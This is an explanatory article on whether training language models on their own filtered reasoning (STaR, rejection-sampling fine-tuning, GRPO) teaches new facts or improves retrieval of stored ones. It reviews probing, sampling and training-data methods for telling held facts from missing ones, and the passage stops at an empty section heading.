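# Does fine-tuning on self-generated rationales teach a language model to use knowledge it already holds?

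## What is fine-tuning on self-generated rationales, and what might it teach?

Fine-tuning on self-generated rationales means training a language model on reasoning it wrote itself. A trainer gives the model questions with known answers, has it write out its reasoning before answering each one, discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer, and trains the model further on the rest. The method uses no textbooks or encyclopedias, and the only human explanations it uses are a handful of worked examples. Researchers first tried it on arithmetic, school mathematics and commonsense questions, and developers still use it in 2026 as one stage in building reasoning models.

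The benefit for arithmetic is easy to understand, since a model can practise carrying digits. Scores on factual and commonsense questions often rise too, which is harder to explain because a fact such as the capital of Australia can't be worked out by reasoning. The model may have had the facts all along and got better at producing them. It may have learned some facts from the answer key, which the trainer uses to separate right answers from wrong ones. Or it may only have got better at taking the test.

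### Facts in the weights

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It does this using billions of numbers called weights, or parameters, which are set mostly in pre-training, when the model is trained to predict a very large body of text. Pre-training also stores a good deal of factual information in the weights. This is called *parametric knowledge*, as opposed to facts that the prompt or a search tool supplies. A *closed-book question* tests parametric knowledge by giving the model only the question. The term "closed-book" goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which describes the model as having to "look up information" in its own parameters.

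A wrong answer to such a question can have two causes. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). The model's weights may not store this fact. It is then a *missing fact*, and no prompt or amount of thinking will retrieve it. Alternatively, the weights may store the fact, but in a way that this question doesn't retrieve. For example, a model can correctly state where Oasis first played, yet fail to name the band when given the club. The fact is then a *held fact*, and the wrong answer is a *retrieval failure*. The paper calls the first case empty shelves and the second lost keys. Telling them apart takes special tests, because the wrong answer looks the same in both cases.

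In this literature, "implicit knowledge" (also "latent" or "hidden" knowledge) means facts that a model's weights store but that the model does not produce when asked. This differs from a looser everyday sense, in which people implicitly know whatever follows from what they know. For example, a model whose weights store that Ann is Bob's mother and that Carol is Ann's mother need not store that Carol is Bob's grandmother. The model may be able to infer the third fact from the other two, which is different from recalling it.

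### Fine-tuning, rationales and pass@k

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training on chosen pairs of prompt and target text. Given prompts $x_i$ and targets $y_i$, it adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase

$$\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

so each step makes the target texts somewhat more probable. The formula is indifferent to who wrote the targets, and the whole method depends on that.

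A *rationale* is text that a model writes before its answer, also called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, suggest that a model asked for Australia's capital may do better if it first writes about the country's major cities and the idea of a purpose-built capital. The model then predicts its answer from text that includes those words, so they can change the answer.

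Models usually sample their output with some randomness, and the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single try succeeds with probability p, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A fact that comes out on 2% of tries thus has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@128 of about 92%, which is why researchers interested in buried facts like large values of k. In practice p is unknown. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) therefore estimates pass@k from n samples of which c are correct:

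$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the pool are all wrong. With two correct answers in ten, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The simpler formula would give 49% from the observed 20%, and it systematically underestimates pass@k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists independent samples for the same prompt and a reasonably large n relative to k as the conditions for the estimate. Multiple-choice questions need extra care because blind guessing among five options gives a pass@10 of 89%.

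### The STaR loop

Later papers cite *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), as the origin of the method. They applied it to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using datasets that included CommonsenseQA, which has 9,741 five-option training questions about everyday life. One question asks what can be used to carry a small dog: a swimming pool, a basket, a dog show, a backyard or one's own home. This question goes through the loop as follows.

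1. **Prompt.** Ten worked examples go in front of the question, each with a short rationale from a human hand. One asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. Its rationale observes that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, that a grocery cart makes the most sense, and that the answer is therefore the cart.
2. **Generate.** GPT-J continues in the same style. The answer must be something that can carry a small dog; baskets are designed to hold things; so the answer is basket. Zelikman and colleagues took the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding), so each question got one attempt per round.
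3. **Filter.** The program compares the chosen option with the answer key. Basket is right, so question, rationale and answer all go into the training set. Nobody checks the rationale.
4. **Rationalize the failures.** Suppose GPT-J had picked the dog show. The program then asks again with the word "CORRECT" next to the basket option, after worked examples that carry the same mark (in the grapes example it stands beside "grocery cart"). The model now only has to write a justification for an answer in plain view. If the result ends in "basket", it joins the training set, with the mark deleted from the question.
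5. **Retrain.** The trainer fine-tunes the *original* GPT-J on the collected set, to avoid the overfitting that might come from training one model over and over. The first round lasts 40 steps, and each later round is 20% longer.
6. **Repeat.** The new model writes the next training set, and the loop goes on until accuracy stops improving.

By the end, plain generation supplied usable rationales for 78.2% of the CommonsenseQA training questions, and rationalization for another 8.5%.

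The fourth step, rationalization, keeps the loop from stalling. Questions the model never gets right contribute nothing to training, so without this step the model stops improving once it can't solve any new ones. But rationalization also changes what the training could be teaching. In the third step, the answer key is used only to filter out text that the model wrote by itself. In the fourth, the prompt includes the correct answer, and the model then trains on an answer it had failed to give, as if it had found it unaided. This step could therefore teach the model a fact that was missing from its weights.

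The justifications can also fail to support the answers. In some runs Zelikman and colleagues included hinted examples in the training itself, and the model seems to have learned that the marked option is always correct. When asked where Billy might have been while he waited with a coffee for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, and concluded that the answer was the train station. Oddly, the answer key also had the train station. They also tried replacing rationalization with sampling at higher randomness, hoping to get more correct answers from more varied attempts. It did, but too many of those answers came with bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

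### Why filtering is a relative of reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RL from here on), a model samples answers, an automatic check grades them, and each update makes the answers that passed more likely. A short derivation shows that filtering and fine-tuning, though it looks cruder, is closely related to RL.

Treat the rationale as a hidden intermediate step: given a question $x$, the model first samples a rationale $r$ and then an answer $a$. The reward $R_x(a)$ is 1 if the answer matches the key for that question and 0 otherwise. The expected number of correct answers over the dataset is then

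$$J(\theta)=\sum_{x}\sum_{r,\,a} p_\theta(r,a\mid x)\,R_x(a).$$

The inner sum runs over every possible rationale and answer to one question, each with its probability times 1 or 0. To increase J, take the gradient with respect to the weights. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, and for any probability $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_{x}\sum_{r,\,a} p_\theta(r,a\mid x)\;R_x(a)\;\nabla\log p_\theta(r,a\mid x).$$

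The first factor is how often the model produces that rationale and answer, so sampling from the model accounts for it. The last factor is an SFT step on the sampled text, and the reward between them multiplies that step by zero when the answer is wrong. So we can estimate this gradient by sampling, discarding the samples with wrong answers and fine-tuning on the rest, as STaR does with its filter. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that STaR only approximates the gradient. Greedy decoding uses one rationale where the formula averages over all of them, and the trainer takes many steps on the same batch before sampling again. Rationalization departs further from the formula because its rationales come from a model that has seen the answer.

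If no sample for a question is correct, every term for that question is zero, which matters a great deal for facts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, stress that no method in this family, however sophisticated, can make progress if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

### Static RFT, iterated RFT and GRPO

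*Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* (RFT) is the general name for sampling a model's outputs, keeping the correct ones and fine-tuning on them. Later work usually credits the name to *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023). In the static version, all samples come from the starting model and the trainer goes through them once. A question may yield several different rationales. For one mathematics problem in that paper, the sampled calculations differ in form or order but all reach 10. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that SFT on filtered samples from a fixed model maximizes a lower bound on the RL objective. The proof uses the inequality $u \ge 1+\log u$, where $u$ is the new model's probability for a sample divided by the old model's. The bound is tight only at $u = 1$, so the old samples become a worse guide as training moves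 the model away from its starting point.

Iterated RFT deals with this by sampling again from the updated model. STaR is an iterated method, but unusually it restarts from the original weights each round. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a technical report on a model for physical-world agents, describes an RFT stage between two stages of RL that also retrains from the clean pre-training checkpoint. In addition to the answer check, a second model scores each rationale for coherence, and the developers favour questions on which four samples agree, to weed out lucky guesses. Training is *on-policy* when the samples always come from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared this "online" RFT with the static kind on two mathematics benchmarks and found little difference early in training but a clear advantage for the online kind later. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its main iterated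 baseline, warns that accuracy-first training, which keeps only successes, often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, is the RL algorithm that appears most often in work on factual recall. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's weight in training is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. RFT would give them weights of 1 and 0. GRPO therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers directly, while RFT lowers it only as a side effect of raising the probability of correct ones. If all eight answers are right, or all wrong, every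 weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that round. Some trainers leave out the division, as Ma and Hewitt do in their closed-book experiments.

Davis and Recht worked out what these weighting schemes aim at. All of them increase some rising function of t, the probability of answering a question correctly. Plain 1-or-0 weights increase t itself. Averaging over only the correct samples for each question, as rejection sampling does, comes close to increasing log t, and GRPO comes close to the arcsine of √t. The slopes of these functions give a feel for the difference. They measure how much a small gain in t counts, depending on where the question starts:

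| Chance of a correct answer so far | 1-or-0 weights | Rejection sampling (log t) | GRPO (2 arcsin √t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 10 |

In theory, then, rejection sampling gives the most weight to correct answers that a model almost never produces, which is where one would look for knowledge it holds but rarely uses. The figures assume very many samples per question. With eight samples and a 1% chance of success, 92% of groups contain no correct answer, and neither method uses them. Davis and Recht see no principled reason to prefer one function to another, since all have the same optimum, a model that always answers correctly.

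### What a model could learn this way

The natural test is on *held-out facts*, which appear in no training example. This is stricter than holding out questions, because two differently worded questions can test the same fact. In *Beyond Reasoning*, for example, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) removed the test questions they found that shared a fact with the training set. The expected result on held-out facts depends on what the training taught.

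Fine-tuning may have taught **retrieval of held facts**. Suppose a model names the right city more often after listing a few candidates. The filter will then keep more rationales that list candidates, and fine-tuning will strengthen a habit that also helps with many questions outside the training set. If so, accuracy on held-out facts will rise where the weights hold the fact and stay the same where they don't. Pass@1 will rise, but pass@k at large k will hardly change, because the model already produced the correct answers occasionally. An answer that never appeared in 256 samples before training but appears afterwards may still have been a held fact with a very small probability.

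Fine-tuning may have taught the model to **combine facts it already holds**. HotpotQA, one of the datasets on which Ma and Hewitt test, consists of questions that require more than one fact. A model could get better at putting the facts together without getting better at recalling any of them. Scores should then rise on held-out multi-fact questions if the model holds the facts they require, but not on questions that need a single fact. An answer reached by combining facts can be mistaken for a new fact. Calderon and colleagues have a category for answers that a model gets right only with thinking, although it fails their tests for having stored the fact. They attribute these answers to inference from other facts or educated guessing, and acknowledge that their tests may sometimes have missed a stored fact.

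Fine-tuning on self-generated rationales could also teach a model **missing facts**, because the answer key determines which rationales are kept. A model that can't tell which of five options is right will still pick the correct one a fifth of the time. The filter keeps only those lucky guesses, and fine-tuning makes them more probable, along with the rationales invented to support them. Picking one of five equally likely options conveys about 2.3 bits of information, which here comes from the answer key. Rationalization transfers information from the answer key more directly. This kind of learning should affect the facts in the training questions but not held-out facts, except those that follow from a trained one.

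Finally, the training may have taught **the expected form of answer**. Ma and Hewitt trained a model with RL on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Its exact-match score, which requires the answer to match a reference answer after minor clean-up, rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. A more lenient score, which extracts the answer from the reply and looks for the reference inside it, rose only from 60.1% to 70.0%, so most of the 27-point gain in exact match came from phrasing. A model can also learn shortcuts for multiple-choice tests. Zelikman and colleagues note that simple heuristics, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, score about 30% on CommonsenseQA without any reasoning. Unlike new facts, these habits carry over to held-out questions in the same format. A gain on held-out questions is therefore evidence that the model didn't merely absorb the answer key, but it could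 reflect either better test-taking or better retrieval. Separating the two requires changing the grader or the format, or looking at questions where the model's earlier answer was wrong even on a generous reading.

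## How can a fact a model holds but fails to retrieve be told from one it lacks?

To show that training improved a model's retrieval, researchers need to know which facts the model held beforehand. They check whether the model produces a fact when given the text it probably learned it from, whether its internal activity favours the right answer over wrong ones, whether the right answer appears in repeated attempts, and whether the fact appears in the training text. The first three tests can detect a fact the model holds, but they can also miss one. Researchers need the training text to show that the model never had the chance to learn a fact.

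### Restoring the original context

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, on the idea that a model should produce a fact most easily in the setting where it learned it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which most pre-training data probably includes, and used an automated pipeline to write ten test items for each. Each fact links two things in the order the article mentions them. If an article names Oasis and then the Boardwalk club, the direct question is "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and the reverse question is "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?"

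Two of the ten items test whether the weights store the fact. One asks the model to continue the article's text from the point where the answer would come. An item about the Scottish band Love and Money, for instance, describes the band's founding in Glasgow, lists three members and breaks off before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. The other item gives the same text followed by a direct question. The models must answer these two without thinking first, because thinking could let them work out the answer from other facts. Four more items are ordinary closed-book questions, two direct and two reverse, in different wordings. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

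A model answers each item eight times, and the item's grade is the share of correct answers among those that are clearly correct or incorrect:

$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}.$$

Two rules turn the grades into verdicts about a fact $f$, where $E_f$ is the pair of context items and $Q_f$ the four closed-book questions:

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q\in E_f:\; g(q)>0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q\in Q_f:\; g(q)>0.5$$

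A fact is thus encoded (their word for held) if the model usually gets *either* context item right, and known only if it usually gets *all four* closed-book questions right. Testing the closed-book questions with and without thinking gives five profiles:

| Profile | With the article text | Closed-book, no thinking | Closed-book, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | pass | pass | pass or fail |
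| Recall with thinking | pass | fail | pass |
| Recall failure | pass | fail | fail |
| Inference without encoding | fail | fail | pass |
| Encoding failure | fail | fail | fail |

A model has a recall failure if it continues the Oasis article with "the Boardwalk" but can't name the band when given the club's name, even after thinking.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. The strongest, such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to directly recall 26–34% of all facts despite having encoded them. With thinking, these recall failures fell to 11–12%. Size mostly helped with storage. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's open model Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of obscure facts (those from the least-read fifth of pages) and 99.5% of popular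 ones (those from the most-read fifth). Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled only 63.3% of the obscure ones, against 84.6% of the popular ones.

The best evidence that the encoding test measures storage is that thinking recovers encoded facts much more often than unencoded ones. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. The paper also gives the second range as 5–15%, but its own profile percentages work out to about 19% for GPT-5-mini. The comparison is weakened because unencoded facts are probably harder in other ways too, and because the strongest models have very few of them. Gemini-3-Pro had about 40, of which thinking recovered about six.

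The method's main weakness is that it requires a model to pass either of two context items but all four closed-book questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any item, independently of the others and with or without the article text. It would pass at least one context item for 99% of facts and all four closed-book questions for only 66%. Those numbers are close to the results for the strongest models, even though context makes no difference to this hypothetical one. Real items about the same fact are surely correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but some of the reported gap must come from the rules. Calderon and colleagues show that their conclusions hold at thresholds as high as 0.99, which is reassuring about the threshold but doesn't test the "either" and "all four" requirements. Comparing one context item with one closed-book question would measure the gap more fairly.

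The test can also misjudge single facts. A model may pass by guessing the answer from the passage, although the pipeline tried to reject passages that allow this. A model that completes the passage correctly 40% of the time fails, even though it may hold the fact, and a model that learned the fact from very different text may fail too.

### Is a reversed question a retrieval failure?

GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Researchers call this the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't say who or what B is. Calderon and colleagues argue that the weights contain the link but the model fails to recall it, whereas many have thought that the weights store the link in one direction only. On multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models. Calderon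 and colleagues reason that a model with no association between A and B should have failed those questions too.

I think this argument proves less than it seems to, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question without the reverse link. With Oasis among the options, it can start from Oasis and check where the band first played, which only takes the forward link. There is also some evidence that models store a fact and its reverse separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined models trained to fill in hidden parts of sentences, which reduces the reversal curse, and found that their internal representations of a fact and its reverse still stayed far apart. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled facts to trace the failures to the order in which models process text, rather than to difficulty with inverse relations. Training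 on both orders largely removed the failures.

The definition of the fact therefore determines whether the reversed question exposes a missing one. If the fact is the proposition that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, a model that can state it holds it, and failing the reversed question is a retrieval failure. If the link from club to band is stored separately and counts as its own fact, the model may well lack it. The first definition suits the study of rationales better, because a model that writes before answering can name some candidate bands and then recall where they first played. With thinking, GPT-5's gap between the two directions shrank from 9 points to 2.

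### Ranking the answers from inside

A different approach is to skip generation and ask whether anything in the model's computation separates the right answer from wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge this way. Take a question $q$, a set $A$ of correct answers ("NYC", "New York City") and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones. Let $S$ be any score that uses the model to judge an answer. Then

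$$K_q=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a)>S(q,w)\big]$$

is the share of correct–wrong pairs that the score puts in the right order. Random scores would get about half of them. A stricter measure, K\*, is 1 if every pair is in order and 0 otherwise.

What K measures depends on the score used to rank answers. *External* scores use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability of generating the answer, that probability corrected for length, and "P(True)", the probability that the model labels the answer correct when shown it. Their *internal* score comes from a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict whether an answer is correct from the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes between input and output). If the internal score ranks answers better than every external one, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

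One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is harder than it sounds, because the B58 is a Volvo bus and "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
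| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

On its own, the model would usually answer BMW. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, though it gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being correct, just above BMW Group at 6.5%. K depends only on the order, so the small gap doesn't lower it.

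The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because such answers are hard to guess. Each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters generated 1,000 sampled answers per question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. Its K was 40% higher on average (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5), with the gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. That share falls to 7.2% if the correct answer must also have a generation probability below 1%.

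Multiple-choice questions show a similar split. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe on hidden states to predict the correct answer and another to predict the answer the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model, and the second was often more than 90% accurate, so the hidden states contained both answers, which sometimes differed.

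### Could the probe be supplying the knowledge?

A probe learns from labelled examples, and if those examples taught it that Volvo makes the B58, its success on that question would not show that Gemma held the fact. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 separate questions and filtered out overlaps with the test facts. For the marriage questions, they also made sure that nobody asked about in one set was an answer in the other. They trained mostly on questions that the model could answer, pairing its correct answer with a wrong one that it gave at high randomness. Otherwise the probe might have learned to recognize which questions the model can answer, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question.

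The probe could still have learned general patterns that have nothing to do with buses, such as that spouses tend to have names from the same country or that full company names are right more often than fragments. We can rule out one such pattern, a preference for whatever the model tends to say. A probe that had learned only that would have ranked the never-sampled answers near the bottom, but for 9% of questions this probe ranked one first.

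Other cues that could give away whether an answer is correct are harder to rule out. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write conclusions to logic problems and trained probes to predict which conclusions were correct. A baseline that used only ten surface features of the text, such as its length and format, matched or beat the probes. Many wrong conclusions were fragments, which made them easy to spot. The answers in *Inside-Out* are names, which offer fewer such cues. But its external scores all come from the model's probabilities, so we don't know how much of the 40% a classifier that sees only the answer's text would recover.

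Villuri and colleagues also object that most so-called hidden knowledge is already in the output. They asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" to all 1,200, but only half followed. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a random valid case scores above a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing.) But the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.89. The model's threshold for answering "yes" was too low, and raising it alone increased accuracy from 50% to 81%.

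This explains Villuri and colleagues' result well but explains *Inside-Out* poorly. K compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change their order, so a misplaced threshold can't lower K. P(True) is much the same kind of score as Villuri and colleagues' yes–no difference, and the probe beat it on every type of question. Their logic and maze tasks also don't test stored facts. Their point still holds in part, because P(True) was the best external score throughout, and it did so well for Llama that the probe could add little. A model asked to check answers can recognize much of what it fails to say.

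Another control is to have the probe read a different model's hidden states. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes that read a different model mostly did about as well as probes that read the model being tested, apparently because similar models both succeed or both fail on about 80% of factual questions. Where the models differed, reading the tested model gave a consistent advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. A probe's success therefore depends a lot on how widely known a fact is. The contribution from the tested model's own memory is modest, at least when the task is to predict success rather than pick the answer.

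### What does it mean if the answer never comes up?

Sampling needs neither the original article nor access to the hidden states. By the simple pass@k formula, the chance that 128 tries all miss an answer with a probability of 0.5% is

$$(1-0.005)^{128}\approx 0.53.$$

A researcher who sorted facts by whether any of 128 samples contained the right answer would put this fact in the "never" group more often than not.

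| Chance per try | Missed in 8 tries | Missed in 128 tries | Missed in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | almost never | almost never |
| 2% | 85% | 8% | almost never |
| 0.5% | 96% | 53% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 88% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Conversely, zero correct answers in 128 samples rules out, at 95% confidence, any probability above about 2.3%, and zero in 1,000 rules out anything above 0.3%. One would need about 600 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the 0.5% answer at least once. Even a very low probability does not show that the model lacks the fact. *Inside-Out* found answers that the probe ranked first but that never appeared among 1,000 samples, which suggests that a model can hold a fact it almost never produces. The probabilities also depend on the wording of the question and the sampler settings, so a different prompt could move the same fact to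 another row of the table.

Sampling can also produce the opposite error, making a model appear to hold a fact it lacks. A model that guesses evenly among the fifty US states when asked where a town is will name the right one at least once in 128 tries about 92% of the time, the same rate as a model that recalls the state on 2% of tries. In *Inside-Out*, the models' most probable answers were correct for 21% of questions, while 1,000 samples contained a correct answer for 44%. When the probe picked the best of the samples, accuracy rose only to 24%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the correct answers the probe did not pick were guesses. One way to check would be to ask the same question about other subjects. If the model answers "Volvo" as often for other buses as for the B58, its occasional "Volvo" for the B58 is not evidence that it holds the fact.

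### Looking in the training text

For most models, nobody outside the developer can check whether a fact was in the training data. OLMo 2 is an exception, since its developers published the data. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used its 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter versions to compare facts the models had seen with facts they had not. For the seen set, they had another model write four-option questions about passages from the training text. For the unseen set, they used news questions about events after March 25, 2025, the cutoff they set for OLMo 2. A wrong answer about an unseen event is the closest this comparison comes to confirming that a model lacks a fact. A wrong answer about a seen fact could mean that the model failed to retrieve it or that training left no lasting trace of it. Knowing that the fact was in the training data isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

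The 7B model correctly answered 54% of the multiple-choice questions about things named exactly once in the training text, and the 32B model 68%. Guessing would give 25%. For frequently mentioned things, the figures were 87% and 92%. A single mention is apparently enough for a model to recognize some facts later, unless the wrong options were easy to rule out without knowing the answer.

Ye and colleagues go further and say that models encode rare facts "with high separability (84%)" but express only 54% of them. It is tempting to subtract one number from the other and call the difference retrieval failure, but they measure different things. The 54% is the share of four-option questions answered correctly. The 84% is the average score that a probe gave to correct answers, and a probe that gave 84% to every answer, right or wrong, would get the same average. Ye and colleagues warn that such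 measures aren't directly comparable and rely on rankings. They do, however, report a second classifier that reads the hidden states and picks one of the four options. Its accuracy can fairly stand next to the model's own. For the 7B model:

| Questions about | Model's own answers | Classifier on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Things mentioned often in the training text | 86.5% | 90.8% |
| Things mentioned once | 53.6% | 75.7% |
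| Current events after the cutoff | 47.5% | 67.1% |

The gap in the second row, 22 points falling to 11 in the 32B model, seems to fit the theory of retrieval failure. The third row weakens this evidence somewhat, because the classifier also beats the model by 20 points on events the model should never have read about. These figures come from an appendix. For the main results, Ye and colleagues filtered out every question that any of the three models answered correctly even once in 11 open-ended attempts. They did this to exclude facts that were available before the cutoff, and they acknowledge that it biases the set towards questions the models fail. Without the filter, the average probe score on current events is 81–83%, about the same as on seen facts from the web.

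Perhaps many questions about "new" events ask about people and places that were in the news long before, or the classifier may pick up on which options sound plausible. In either case, a classifier's higher accuracy does not show that the model holds the fact in question. The classifier did much worse on the other news set, RealTime QA (38%, against 25% for the model).

The count can also miss a fact that appears only in paraphrase or under another name, because Ye and colleagues look for exact names.

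### When the tests disagree

Much of the disagreement between tests comes from how much help each one gives. Sampling supplies only the question, a probe scores a candidate answer, and the context test supplies surrounding text. Suppose a model was trained on the Oasis article and is asked which band first played at the Boardwalk. It may fail to name Oasis in 128 samples, even though a probe ranks Oasis first among the candidates and the model completes the article easily. The fact looks missing under sampling because the question alone doesn't bring it out, but the other two tests show that it is in the weights.

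In other cases, the tests really do conflict. If the model saw a fact once in training but now fails to produce it under any conditions, the fact counts as seen by exposure but missing by every other test. Exposure is the poorer guide here, because training on a fact doesn't guarantee that the model retains it. A fact that no document states but that follows from several others counts as unseen, yet the model may answer correctly after thinking. Strictly speaking, it has worked the fact out and didn't already hold it. If a probe favours the right answer about an event from after the training cutoff, the model should still be classed as lacking the fact, unless the answer was already known or guessable beforehand.

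### Is "held" a matter of degree?

The tests measure the probability of an answer, the grade on an item, or the share of pairs in the right order, all of which vary by degree. The yes-or-no verdicts come from thresholds that someone chose. These degrees are of two kinds, and only one concerns retrieval.

A model might produce one fact without help, need a few sentences of thinking to produce another, and need most of a Wikipedia paragraph to produce a third. It seems reasonable to say that it holds all three but can access some more easily than others.

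The other is partial knowledge. A model might have learned only that a novel's author was a nineteenth-century Russian. It would then rank Turgenev above Hemingway and every other American, and might get 90% of the pairs right without having stored the author's name. The average K could be the same for a model that has fully stored the name but rarely produces it. K\* mostly separates the two cases, because the right answer must rank above every wrong one, including the other Russians. Gekhman and colleagues found the probe ahead on K\* as well, for every model and type of question, which supports the case for hidden knowledge.

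No number of failed prompts can establish that a model lacks a fact. A model clearly holds a fact if it reliably produces it in some setting that doesn't give the answer away and where a guess would be unlikely to succeed. It clearly lacks a fact if the answer can't be guessed and the fact either arose after the model's training or was made up by the experimenters. For everything in between, fine-tuning experiments do better to measure how accessible each fact was beforehand and report the gains at each level than to sort facts into held and missing. If experimenters labelled a fact missing whenever 128 samples contained no correct answer, they would mislabel over half of the facts that the model produces once in 200 tries. If training then brought those facts out, the experimenters would wrongly report that it had taught the model something new.

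## What did the first self-taught reasoners show on commonsense questions?

In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues used STaR to train GPT-J on CommonsenseQA, a test designed to require everyday knowledge. They compared the model's accuracy before and after training, but did not check which facts it held beforehand. Accuracy roughly doubled, although the model had read almost nothing new apart from the questions and their answers. That result made people ask where the extra correct answers came from.

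### A test of everyday knowledge

Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) wanted the questions in *CommonsenseQA* to be easy for people to answer without looking anything up. They started from ConceptNet, a large graph that links everyday concepts through relations such as "at location" and "causes". A paid worker saw one concept, such as *river*, and three others linked to it by the same relation, such as *waterfall*, *bridge* and *valley*. The worker then wrote three questions about rivers, each with a different one of the three as its only right answer. The waterfall question asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. Each question also got two more wrong options, one from the graph and one from the worker, for a total of five options. Two other workers then tried each question, and Talmor and colleagues kept the 12,247 that at least one of them got right.

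The questions come without a passage to read, so answering them requires prior knowledge, such as that water drops from a waterfall. Guessing scores 20%. Simple word similarity scores 29.1% with word representations that draw on ConceptNet itself, but only 22.3% with general-purpose ones. A majority vote of five people scored 88.9%. The best model at the time, an early language model called BERT-large, scored 55.9% after fine-tuning. Talmor and colleagues took its lead over guessing as a sign that language models store a lot of commonsense information.

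When Talmor and colleagues labelled 100 CommonsenseQA questions by what made them easy or hard, only 13 needed "factoid" knowledge, such as the number of hours in a day. More often, a wrong option was nearly right. For example, fresh cake is a wrong answer for something cool and sweet to eat on a hot day, because it is sweet but not cool. When they replaced the carefully chosen wrong options with random concepts, BERT-large scored 92.3%. A model can therefore hold every relevant fact about cake and still choose it. This makes CommonsenseQA a fair test of whether a model applies the knowledge it stores, though a poor test of whether its weights store a particular fact.

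### Explanations before STaR

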